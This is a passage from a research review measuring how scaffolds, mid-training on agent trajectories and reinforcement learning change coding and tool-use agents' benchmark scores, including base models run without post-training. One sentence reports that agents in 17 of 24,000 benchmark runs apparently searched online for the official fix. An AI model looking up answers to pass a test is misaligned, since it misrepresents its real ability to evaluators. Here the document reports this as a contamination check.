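These are medians over many pairs of runs. A scaffold that is better at certain tasks should win the same ones each time. Liu and Han checked this for two models, using tasks on which two scaffolds got different results in both of two runs. The same scaffold won both times in 5 cases and the winner changed in 7, which is about what chance would produce. When they compared the two models within one scaffold, the same model won both times in 10 of 15 cases.

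On a larger set of 445 easier tasks, the success rates of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models. Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions at every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. The longer instructions and additional tools therefore made no measurable difference to the average success rate.

### Why the results disagree

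Many of the largest gaps come from a scaffold that stops the model from using an ability it already has. Liu and Han cite a test in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. In their own experiment with Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, probably because of a limit on the length of a single response. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code told the model to continue but OpenCode did not, and OpenCode lost 33 tasks as a result. Yet with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

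The GAIA result has a similar weakness. The ReAct loop had a web browser where the other two scaffolds had web search, and it had no text editor, so some of the 28 points may reflect the tools rather than how the scaffold organised the work. Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual. Liu and Han saw a hint of this with one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent when its reasoning was turned off but none in the two more elaborate scaffolds.

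Leaderboards have a different problem, because teams choose which scaffold to pair with which model. A team with more time may build a better scaffold, choose a better model and tune the two together. Scaffolds can also change while keeping the same name. One team made three submissions under the same scaffold name with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on different dates, and solved 198, 277 and then 314 of the 500 tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore say that their figures do not measure the causal effect of changing the scaffold.

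The two grids disagree partly because they compared different models and scaffolds. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the scaffold part is about thirty times the model part, while in Dan and colleagues' grid, the model part is about nine times the scaffold part. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard, which suits a thesis about models of similar strength but makes the model part small. Their weakest scaffold also lacked basic error handling, which made the scaffold part large. Dan and colleagues compared three working scaffolds and included one clearly weaker model, Inkling. Without Inkling, the model part is only about twice the scaffold part, and both are small enough to be mostly chance.

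The 0.3% figure also makes the scaffold's effect sound smaller than it is. It is a share of the variance in single attempts, which either pass or fail, so luck and differences between tasks account for almost all of that variance. Averaged over the three models, the scaffolds' scores ranged from 92.2% to 95.2%, a three-point difference that would matter to a company choosing a product.

Stronger models may also need less help from the scaffold. Inkling's scores varied by 7.5 points across scaffolds, and those of the two stronger models by less than 2. On the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold, while Inkling solved between 21 and 32, so the difference is not just because the stronger models were near the maximum. When Liu and Han removed either the file-editing tools or the shell from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved nearly the same number of the 45 hard tasks as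 before, so a capable model could apparently do the same work with whichever tools remained.

Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models on GAIA, but found this only on the easier questions. Excluding runs affected by a bug, the gap between the best and worst scaffold on those questions was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. A strong model may not need a scaffold's help on tasks it finds easy but still benefit from it on harder ones.

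Someone who downloads a model can try several free scaffolds and keep the best, so gaps between good scaffolds matter more to them than gaps caused by a faulty one. The controlled studies suggest that good scaffolds usually differ by a few points. A developer therefore cannot expect outsiders to get poor results just because they lack a sophisticated scaffold, at least if the model can already work as an agent.

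### ARC-AGI-3

Even the strongest current models can depend heavily on one feature of a scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tests models in two scaffolds. The standard one carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it grows long.

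In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard scaffold and 100% with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) also reports the 100% score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives a more detailed comparison for the previous version of the model.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
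|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking raised the score by 24 points in the standard scaffold but made almost no difference with the adapter. A likely explanation is that without its earlier reasoning, the model has to rebuild its understanding of the game from its notes each time, and more thinking helps it do this better. At high effort, the full test cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $41,000 without it.

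OpenAI had noticed the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once the scaffold retained its reasoning and condensed long conversations.

Two people could therefore report very different abilities for the same weights. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%, while ARC Prize's best figure for the standard scaffold is 62.7%. The higher-scoring scaffold kept reasoning that the model had already produced and that the standard scaffold discarded; it did not teach the model to reason about unfamiliar games. Anyone running published weights on their own computer can also keep this reasoning, because it is text that their software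 can store.

### Searching for a better scaffold automatically

A program can also search for a good scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI introduced in 2025, starts with one simple coding agent. A frozen model rewrites the agent's code, and the program tests each new version on programming tasks. Versions that work go into an archive, and later versions can build on them. Over the search, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. The model's changes included better tools for editing files.

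Meta-Harness, from 2026, lets a coding agent read the code, scores and run records of all earlier scaffolds before it writes the next one. Zhang and colleagues list its score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, as 76.4%. They also cite a related system, Agentic Harness Engineering, which raised GPT-5.4's score on the same benchmark from 69.7% to 77.0%.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, describe a search that diagnoses individual failures. The model doing the tasks was GPT-5-mini, and a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, improved its scaffold in four steps:

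1. GPT-5-mini attempts a small batch of tasks.
2. Claude reads the records, finds the cause of each success or failure and proposes a change to the instructions, tools or memory.
3. Claude compares the proposals from the whole batch and discards those that would help with only one task.
4. The program applies the remaining changes and starts the next batch.

On SWE-bench, agents often committed their changes to the code's version history before submitting, which left the submission empty. A rule to check for this before finishing raised the success rate by more than 2 points on its own.

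The search used only about 20 tasks from each domain. Across thirteen sets of new tasks, the average score was 66.2%, compared with 60.1% for the best human-designed scaffold and 60.6% for the best other automatic method. The score rose from 64.5% to 77.0% on exercises with the NumPy library, but by less than 2 points on the two software repositories. When GPT-5-mini improved its own scaffold, the result did not beat the human designs in most domains. Much of the benefit therefore came from Claude's knowledge, which the weaker model received through the scaffold.

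Hao and colleagues also estimate how many solvable issues a single scaffold misses. They compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on the same 300 software issues. Between them, the agents solved 184 different issues, but the best agent solved only 147. They conclude that the other 37 were within the model's ability and that the best scaffold had missed them.

Some of those 37 are probably luck. If a model has a 30% chance of solving an issue on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts with the same scaffold is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Hao and colleagues did not compare the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one. Liu and Han's reruns suggest that repeated runs alone would produce many of the extra successes. To benefit from the rest, a user would need to know which scaffold to choose for each issue, or have a way to recognise a correct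 solution among five.

### An early estimate in units of training compute

In 2023, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* introduced a way to measure such gains, the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more pretraining compute would be needed to produce the same improvement. If a tool raises a model's score as much as five times the pretraining compute would, its gain is 5. The paper reports a typical gain of 5 to 20 in its summary and 5 to 30 in its main text.

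Besides scaffolds, these figures cover fine-tuning on better data and training models to use new tools, neither of which is possible with frozen weights. The one-time cost of each method was less than a tenth of the cost of pretraining, and often less than a thousandth, though some methods made the model up to 100 times as expensive to run. Epoch AI concluded that safety policies need a margin for improvements made after a model's release. The estimate is based on the models and benchmarks of 2023, so it may not apply to current models.

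### Nearly all of these models were already post-trained

The agents in these comparisons, like most frozen agents, ran almost entirely on post-trained models, and the recent models had already learned to use tools. Claude Code and Codex also ran models from their own developers. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much the scaffold matters for a base model.

Post-training may explain why good scaffolds give such similar results. A model that has learned to run commands, read errors and edit files can do so in any scaffold that lets it. Training can also tie a model to one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a 2026 study by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on trajectories from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied much less. A bare text predictor has neither these general skills nor a tie to one scaffold's format,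 so it could depend on its scaffold far more than these models do, or fail in all of them. Few researchers have tested this, although METR compared the gains from post-training and from scaffolding for GPT-4 in 2024.

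## Agents built from models with no post-training

Base models show most clearly what a scaffold can do alone, because none of their behaviour comes from post-training. The ReAct agents of 2022 ran on a base model, but agent builders soon switched to post-trained models, which were easier to work with. For years, hardly anyone measured how much the switch helped.

### Raw GPT-4

In March 2024 METR compared several versions of GPT-4, including the raw pretrained model, on 195 tasks such as repairing a faulty server, building a small web service and answering difficult science questions. Each version ran in a basic scaffold with two tools, a shell and Python, and the raw model also had a demonstration of agent behaviour in its context. METR then improved the scaffold around the June 2023 version.

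| Model | Scaffold | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw GPT-4 | Basic, with a demonstration | 5% (±2) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Basic | 30% (±6) |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | METR's best | 38% (±6) |

Post-training multiplied the success rate by six, about as large a gain as METR got from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. The further gain from scaffolding was not statistically significant. Part of it also came from training, because the best scaffold generated eight possible actions at each step and chose among them with a reward model, which METR had fine-tuned from GPT-4 on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

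The 5% is probably too low. METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model and thought that more work would raise its score. METR also chose some groups of tasks because an agent running on GPT-4 Turbo, a post-trained model, could do at least a few of them, which may exaggerate the differences between agents. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, when the web held few records of language-model agents for the model to learn from.

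### Exam questions made from agent runs

In *APTBench*, Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025) considered it infeasible to run base models on whole agent tasks, because these models struggle with complex instructions and long interactions. They instead turned records of successful runs into about 6,000 questions. A typical question shows a task and the first few steps of a run, then asks the model to pick the best next plan from several options or to write the next command. For many questions, another language model made the wrong options by introducing errors into the right one, for example by leaving out a step.

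Base models of similar size scored very differently. On the software questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 38.8% and SmolLM3-3B 24.3%. Qin and colleagues attribute such gaps mainly to whether the developer chose pretraining data with agents in mind. That is plausible, but these models come from different companies and differ in other ways too.

In *Before They Can Solve*, a study from NVIDIA, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) checked 1,682 of APTBench's software questions and judged 43.2% invalid, because the official answer was wrong or was not the only right one. In one question, options A and C were identical, but only A counted as correct. Even so, when the NVIDIA team ranked ten base models by their average score on the software questions, the order was close to that of their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified, with a rank correlation of 0.88 (1 would mean the same order). APTBench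 is therefore a fair guide to which base model will make the best agent after post-training, but it can't show whether a base model could work as an agent without post-training.

### An agent run as an unfinished document

A year later, much the same team found a way to run base models on whole tasks. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, start from the fact that a base model continues documents. Their method, ASAP (Agent Scaffold Adaptation for Pretraining Evaluation), presents the agent's run as a document that breaks off partway. It makes three changes to an existing scaffold and none to the weights:

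1. **A plain log.** The context has no system prompt or chat format. Each step begins with a Markdown heading for the model's thinking, followed by a command and its output, each between XML tags. Pages that mix prose, commands and output in this way are common in pretraining text.
2. **A borrowed opening.** The log already contains three steps when the base model takes over. They come from a post-trained model's run on the same task. The team checked that the opening did not give away the solution.
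3. **One hint for each of two failures.** If the model submits before it has edited anything, the scaffold rejects the submission and reminds it to edit at least one source file. If it keeps repeating an action, the scaffold suggests a different approach. When either failure happens again, the run ends.

The log format greatly affected the success rate. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the base version of Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 33.0% of attempts with the mixed format, 27.0% with XML alone, 21.7% with Markdown alone and 4.3% with JSON, a strict data format that many tool-calling systems use. Testing only JSON would have greatly underestimated the model's ability to act.

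### Results for six base models

Qin and colleagues ran six open base models on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, eight times each, in adapted versions of two well-known scaffolds. Pass@8 counts the tasks solved at least once, and the "All 8" columns count those solved every time.

| Base model | SWE-agent: Pass@1 | Pass@8 | All 8 | OpenHands: Pass@1 | Pass@8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
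| Qwen3-30B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 18.2 | 0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 44.8 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 55.4 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 61.8 | 69 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 60.8 | 70 |

The best of these frozen base models repaired real software in more than a third of attempts. Size explains little of the variation. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion weights, beat GLM-4.5, with 355 billion. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.5-35B succeeded nearly five times as often as Qwen3-30B, a similarly sized model from the same developer's previous generation.

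Qwen3.5-35B's successes were spread unevenly over the 500 tasks. In eight attempts at each task, it solved 67 tasks every time and 56% at least once, but never solved the other 44%. If it had the same 34.2% chance on every task, it would solve about 96% of them at least once (1 − 0.658⁸) and almost none all eight times (0.342⁸ × 500 ≈ 0.1). Qwen3-30B solved 121 tasks at least once but none every time.

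The team also tested command-line work on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) and web research on BrowseComp-Plus, which has 830 questions that an agent must answer by searching a fixed collection of documents.

| Base model | Terminal-Bench: Pass@1 | Pass@8 | All 8 | BrowseComp-Plus: Pass@1 | Pass@8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 13.8 | 20.2 | 5 | 17.4 | 32.9 | 29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.5 | 20.2 | 4 | 14.6 | 30.7 | 20 |
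| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 33.7 | 6 | 23.3 | 37.5 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19.8 | 30.3 | 10 | 20.5 | 34.9 | 54 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26.7 | 44.9 | 11 | 26.3 | 43.0 | 97 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 25.8 | 41.6 | 10 | 29.4 | 46.5 | 125 |

The same two models lead on both benchmarks, but the best model did only about twice as well as the worst here, compared with five to ten times as well on SWE-bench Verified.

### What the post-trained versions do better

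Qin and colleagues compared the base versions of Qwen3.5-35B and MiMo-V2.5 in ASAP with the post-trained versions in the ordinary SWE-agent scaffold. The table gives percentages of all runs on SWE-bench Verified, except in the fourth row, which gives percentages of the runs in which a test had failed.

| | Qwen3.5-35B: base | Post-trained | MiMo-V2.5: base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
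| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Edited the code again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Submitted the work explicitly | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The base models already explore, edit and test in most runs. Their main weaknesses are recovering from a failed test and submitting their work. A scaffold can partly make up for a missing submission by grading the code as it stands when the run ends. The scaffold here must have done this, because more base-model runs solved the task than submitted it. Recovery is harder for a scaffold to supply, because it requires working out why the test failed.

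The two base models also failed in different ways. In a closer look at 100 tasks, Qwen3.5-35B changed the code more often, but only 43.6% of its changes passed the tests, compared with 63.3% for MiMo-V2.5. MiMo-V2.5 more often explored until the run ended without editing anything.

The 15-point gap between the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B probably understates the difference between them. Yu and colleagues list a score of 69.2% for the post-trained version on the same benchmark, about 20 points higher than it scored in this scaffold. The base model in ASAP scores about half of that 69.2%, and the ratio is the same for MiMo-V2.5.

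### Starting without help

The borrowed opening is the weakest point in this evidence because it can show the base model the layout of the project or a file that may be relevant to the fault, as well as how the log works. Qin and colleagues varied the opening's length on 100 tasks, and the table gives the Pass@1 results.

| Borrowed steps | Qwen3.5-35B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 28.0 |
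| 1 | 27.7 | 32.0 |
| 3 | 33.0 | 42.0 |

Some longer openings revealed parts of the correct fix, so the team stopped at three. Using openings from a different model changed the scores by at most three points. The openings raised one model's score by 9 points and the other's by 14, and about two-thirds or more of the success remains without them. The team did not try an opening from an unrelated task, which would have separated the effect of learning the format from that of learning about the project. An unrelated opening is also more realistic for a user with a new task, since anyone who can get a post-trained agent to begin the job could usually let it finish.

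Yu and colleagues got much worse results when they gave six base models only the task statement and an ordinary scaffold. Five solved nothing on SWE-bench Verified, including the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose post-trained version scores 80.6%. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B, solved 20.2%, not far from its 24.0% in ASAP with no opening. The NVIDIA team suspects that it did better because it was more familiar with text in the format of agent runs, not because it was better at programming.

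Qwen3.5-35B is the only base model that both teams ran from a cold start, so nobody knows how the other five would do in ASAP. They might do fairly well. The NVIDIA team reports that many base models fail because they can't reliably write a well-formed tool call, and the JSON result shows how much a change of format can help.

Another of the NVIDIA experiments suggests that some of these models have more ability than their zeros imply. The team took successful runs by leading post-trained models, replayed them and ran the task's tests after changes to the code. The decisive step is the first one after which the tests pass:

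T* = min{T : the tests pass after step T}

They then gave a base model everything before T* and let it continue alone. The base version of Nemotron-3-Super, which had solved nothing when starting from scratch, solved 34.6% of a set of long programming tasks at least once in 32 attempts. By T*, however, the stronger model had usually done most of the work, including finding the fault. The result shows that the base model can often make the last repair, which is a much smaller job than running the whole task.

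The decisive step also gives a developer a cheap way to estimate how good an agent a base model could become. The software measures how well the model predicts the decisive action, in bits per byte:

BPB = −Σ log₂ p(token | everything before it) / length of the action in bytes

A lower number means that the model assigned the action a higher probability. Across ten base models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the SWE-bench Verified scores of the post-trained versions. HumanEval, a popular test of writing short functions, had a correlation of −0.39, so it would have misled a developer trying to judge whether a release could become a capable agent.

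### What light fine-tuning would add

If a scaffold cannot get a base model to work as an agent, the obvious remedy is fine-tuning, but weights designed to resist fine-tuning are supposed to block this. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three base models on the same 16.8 billion tokens. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from zero to 28.5% for Nemotron-3-Nano, from zero to 53.1% for Nemotron-3-Super, and from 20.2% to 61.2% for Qwen3.5-35B. Blocking fine-tuning could therefore keep models like the two Nemotrons from becoming useful agents, unless a better scaffold can make them work.

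Qin and colleagues fine-tuned models on a much smaller set of 70,000 examples and compared the results with ASAP. Qwen3-30B rose from 7.4% to 19.6% and Gemma 4 from 7.1% to 18.7%. Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B gained only about three points each, to 24.6% and 37.5%. For the two Qwen3.5 models, a good log format and a borrowed opening worked almost as well as light fine-tuning. One likely reason is that these models had already learned much of what the 70,000 examples teach during pretraining.

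### Memorised answers

SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from the public histories of well-known Python projects, and some of these problems were in the training data of recent models. A model that has memorized a fix can pass the tests without solving the problem. Qin and colleagues checked whether agents looked up answers online during the runs, but this check cannot detect memorized fixes. Of 24,000 runs, agents tried to reach the internet in 144 and seemed to be looking for the official fix in 17, far too few to affect the scores.

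The gap between the best and worst base models was much wider on SWE-bench Verified than on the other two benchmarks. This may be partly because models had memorised fixes, or because developers trained the stronger models on more records of software work. Either way, the best base models' scores of roughly 26% to 29% on Terminal-Bench and BrowseComp-Plus are a safer estimate of their ability on unfamiliar tasks than their 38% or 39% on SWE-bench Verified.

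### Agent records in the pretraining data

Developers now often include agent trajectories in the last part of pretraining, which many of them call mid-training. They still call the result a base model because post-training comes later.

Qin and colleagues saved copies of their own 30-billion-parameter model during pretraining and ran each one in ASAP on SWE-bench Verified.

| End of stage | Training data | Context length in training | Pass@1 |
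|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Higher-quality text, with questions and answers and examples of following instructions | 8,000 tokens | 10.15% |
| 3 | Trajectory-like data added | 32,000 tokens | 27.30% |
| 4 | Trajectory-like data continued | 128,000 tokens | 29.95% |
| 5 | Trajectory-like data continued | 256,000 tokens | 30.65% |

During stage 2, the share of the model's tool calls that were valid rose from 79.8% to 97.1%, so it had learned to use the interface before it saw any trajectories. But at the end of that stage, only 36.3% of its runs produced a change that could be applied to the code. After stage 3, that figure was 63.9%, and the model tested its work more often and got stuck in loops less often.

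The trajectories may not account for the whole 17-point rise, because the context length also quadrupled in that stage. Reading a few source files can easily take more than 8,000 tokens. The stage 2 model had to handle longer runs with YaRN, a technique for stretching a model past the length it was trained on, and it may have failed some tasks only because it handled the extra length poorly. The later stages added more trajectories and context but gained little, so they do not help separate the two causes.

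*MidTool* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the base model and the fine-tuning fixed and changed only the data the model trained on in between. It tested Qwen3-4B, a small model, on three benchmarks. BFCL checks whether a model calls functions correctly, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe sets tasks with real tools, such as browser control and web search. The table gives success rates after fine-tuning.

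| Data added before fine-tuning | BFCL | τ²-bench | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Technical documents and code | 42.3 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| The same, plus agent trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| The same documents, plus exercises written from them | 44.7 | 9.0 | 1.1 |
| All of these | 50.3 | 12.2 | 5.0 |

Trajectories helped the model write correct calls, but without the exercises they made it worse on the other two tests. Only the full mixture, in which trajectories made up just 9% of the tokens, improved every reported measure. The model evidently learns something from trajectories, but how much depends on what else is in the data.

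The largest reported gain comes from Yandex's technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes an 80-billion-weight model whose final pretraining stage consists of 280 billion tokens of reasoning and agent data. Yandex briefly fine-tuned copies from before and after that stage in the same way. The earlier copy then solved 31.0% of SWE-bench Verified, and the later one solved 54.2%. Gains on other agent tests were smaller, between 1.4 and 7.9 points for a single attempt.

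This stage also combined reasoning data with records of tool use, but the Yandex report describes an earlier trial that helps separate their effects. After the same fine-tuning, a version trained on reasoning without tool use did much worse than Qwen3.5-35B on most agent tests. Adding records of tool use to pretraining closed much of the gap and made later reinforcement learning more stable and effective.

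Other teams found smaller effects. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports that adding trajectories to mid-training raised a 72-billion-parameter model's final score from 56.5% to 57.8%, and *Youtu-LLM* (2025) reports a rise from 31.1% to 33.9% on GAIA. Both compared models after post-training, which can teach much of the same behaviour. A user who cannot fine-tune the model would probably see a larger difference.

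The use of agent records in mid-training is spreading. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), an open recipe for mid-training, uses 39.4 billion tokens of them. In an early sample of 859,176 trajectories, about a third had more than 20 model turns. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes running an agent on large numbers of constructed tasks to collect trajectories for mid-training.

### What "base" means for a release

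A recent base model may therefore be far from a bare text predictor. The pretraining data for Yandex's model, for example, includes trajectories from the company's own reinforcement learning runs, so the published base model has learned from the products of agentic reinforcement learning without going through it. Yandex released only the version from after the agent stage, along with a conversation format that supports tool calls and matches the one used in pretraining.

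If a developer published a model like this with weights that could not be trained further, users could still run it in a scaffold such as ASAP. If it performed like the better models that Qin and colleagues tested, it would complete a quarter to a third of fairly demanding tasks on the first attempt. Its weights would still reflect agent training, even though the developer had left out post-training.

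A developer who wanted a weaker agent could leave the trajectories out of the training data, and the model might lose little of its ordinary usefulness. Between the middle and the end of stage 3, the model that Qin and colleagues trained improved by 4.35 points as an agent, while its average on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics and code rose by only 0.09. Nobody has trained two models that differ only in whether their training included trajectories, then compared them both as agents and as question-answering tools. The closest evidence comes from the stage 2 copy, which had no deliberately added trajectories and a short context, and still solved about one task in ten.

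## What further training on agent tasks adds

Base models in a good scaffold already explore, edit and test, but they often fail to recover when a test fails. Developers usually teach them to recover through agentic reinforcement learning, which a user with training-resistant weights could not do. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such a user's agents would perform worse mainly on long runs. Training made the models better at recovering from mistakes but did not improve their individual actions overall.

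### How agentic reinforcement learning works

Both studies used GRPO, the algorithm that added a little to a good memory in the experiments described earlier. In an agent setting, one round has four steps:

1. The software picks a task, and the current model attempts it several times in an ordinary scaffold, often 8 or 16 times.
2. A program scores each finished run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Nobody grades the steps in between.
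3. The software gives each run an A, as in the memory experiments: the run's score minus the group's average, here also divided by the standard deviation of the scores.
4. It adjusts the weights to make runs with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. It ignores the tool results, which the model did not write. A penalty keeps the model from drifting far from where it started.

The next round uses the updated model. If two of eight runs succeed, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an A of about 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training reinforces every token in a successful run equally, even those in a pointless detour. Useful steps stand out only over many runs, because they occur more often in successes than in failures.

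The model learns nothing from a group of equal scores, so the method can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. A model that solves a task once in a hundred attempts will produce at least one success in a group of 16 only about 15% of the time. The model also learns nothing from tasks that are too easy. Liu, Qian and colleagues found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) that up to 80% of their training prompts gave no learning signal because every attempt earned the same reward.

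### New abilities or more reliable ones

If training raises a model's success rate from 30% to 60%, the model may have learned to solve tasks it never could before, or it may solve the same tasks more often. The difference matters to someone using a frozen model, because extra attempts can partly make up for unreliability if the user can recognise a correct answer, but they cannot supply an ability the model lacks.

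In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable. Given enough attempts, the original model matched the trained one. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise holds that the limits of the starting model remain "largely unbreached". It attributes this to sparse rewards, the huge number of possible actions and training only on the model's own attempts.

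Agents might be different, because they can use what they find at one step to decide on the next. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) tested this with Pass@(k,T), the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds when each may take at most T turns. The turn limit matters for a question such as "What is the nationality of the director of this film?" An agent that does not know the director has to find the name before it can look up the nationality, so a thousand attempts with one search each may all fail where a single attempt with two searches succeeds.

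To estimate the measure, a researcher runs n attempts at a task with the turn limit T and counts the successes, c. Then

Pass@(k,T) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the estimate is 1.6% for k = 1, 50% for k = 32 and 100% for k = 64. With k = n, the average over a set of tasks is simply the share of tasks that the model solved at least once.

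### Questions that need two searches

Zhai and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small post-trained model, on the same 200 questions. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding only a correct final answer. They fine-tuned the other to imitate 200 expert runs, which they built from the dataset's notes on where the evidence was. For each question, the agent could search ten paragraphs, two of which held the answer.

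The three models were then tested on three kinds of problems, with 100 problems of each kind and 64 attempts at each problem. Each attempt at a search question could use up to five rounds.

| | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools: success per attempt | 42.5% | 43.3% | 42.7% |
| Solved at least once | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches: success per attempt | 18.6% | 27.8% | 39.8% |
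| Solved at least once | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Two dependent searches: success per attempt | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Solved at least once | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues base their main claim on questions where the second search requires something found in the first. The model trained with reinforcement learning succeeded slightly less often per attempt than the starting model, but it solved more of these questions in at least one attempt. They conclude that the training expanded what the agent could do, unlike in the earlier work on mathematics.

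The differences are very small. Reinforcement learning gained five questions and lost one. If each of those six changes were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. A copy of the model saved 150 steps before the end of the same training run solved 78 questions, compared with 81 for the final model. Imitation gained three questions and lost seven, which could also easily be chance. The evidence for a difference between the two training methods is stronger, since reinforcement learning solved nine questions that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved.

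Failing a question 64 times also does not show that a model cannot solve it. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 64 about half the time (0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53). The starting model may already have been able to solve some of the five "new" questions.

In its failed runs on all five questions, the starting model found the first piece of information but did not use it properly. It reworded the first question, searched too narrowly or picked out the wrong name. The trained model's first searches were nearly the same, but it copied the right name into the next search. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a shift of probability towards strategies that the starting model already had. Imitation made the searches much less varied, so additional attempts had less chance of finding something new. In 64 attempts per question, the model trained by imitation produced about 15 different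 search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

On the questions with independent searches, lowering the scaffold's limit on rounds would have helped as much as reinforcement learning. The starting model succeeded in 18.6% of attempts with a limit of five rounds and 31.6% with a limit of two. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 27.8% and 29.9%. Its apparent advantage came from coping better with rounds it did not need, which the lower limit removes. With a limit of two, the model trained by imitation still scored highest, at 41.0%.

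### When imitation works better

Imitation can also improve agents. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) compared the methods on six post-trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, imitation was best in 15 of 18 settings, and it raised the smallest model's accuracy on one dataset from 66.0% to 85.6%. When the datasets differed, reinforcement learning was best in 29 of 54 settings and imitation in 19, but the average difference between them was less than one point.

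Laskar and colleagues scored whether the model wrote the expected tool calls, while Zhai and colleagues scored the final answer. Examples can show a model what a correct call looks like. They help less when the next step depends on the result of the last one, especially if every example follows the same template. Imitation also requires good examples, whereas reinforcement learning requires only tasks and a way to score them.

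### Recovering from mistakes

In November, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, looked at individual actions as well as whole runs. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on several kinds of task:

- FrozenLake, a game in which the agent has to cross a grid without falling into holes
- DeepCoder-MT, in which it writes a program, sees which tests fail and revises it
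- BFCL, the tool-calling test mentioned earlier
- InterCode-SQL, in which it writes database queries

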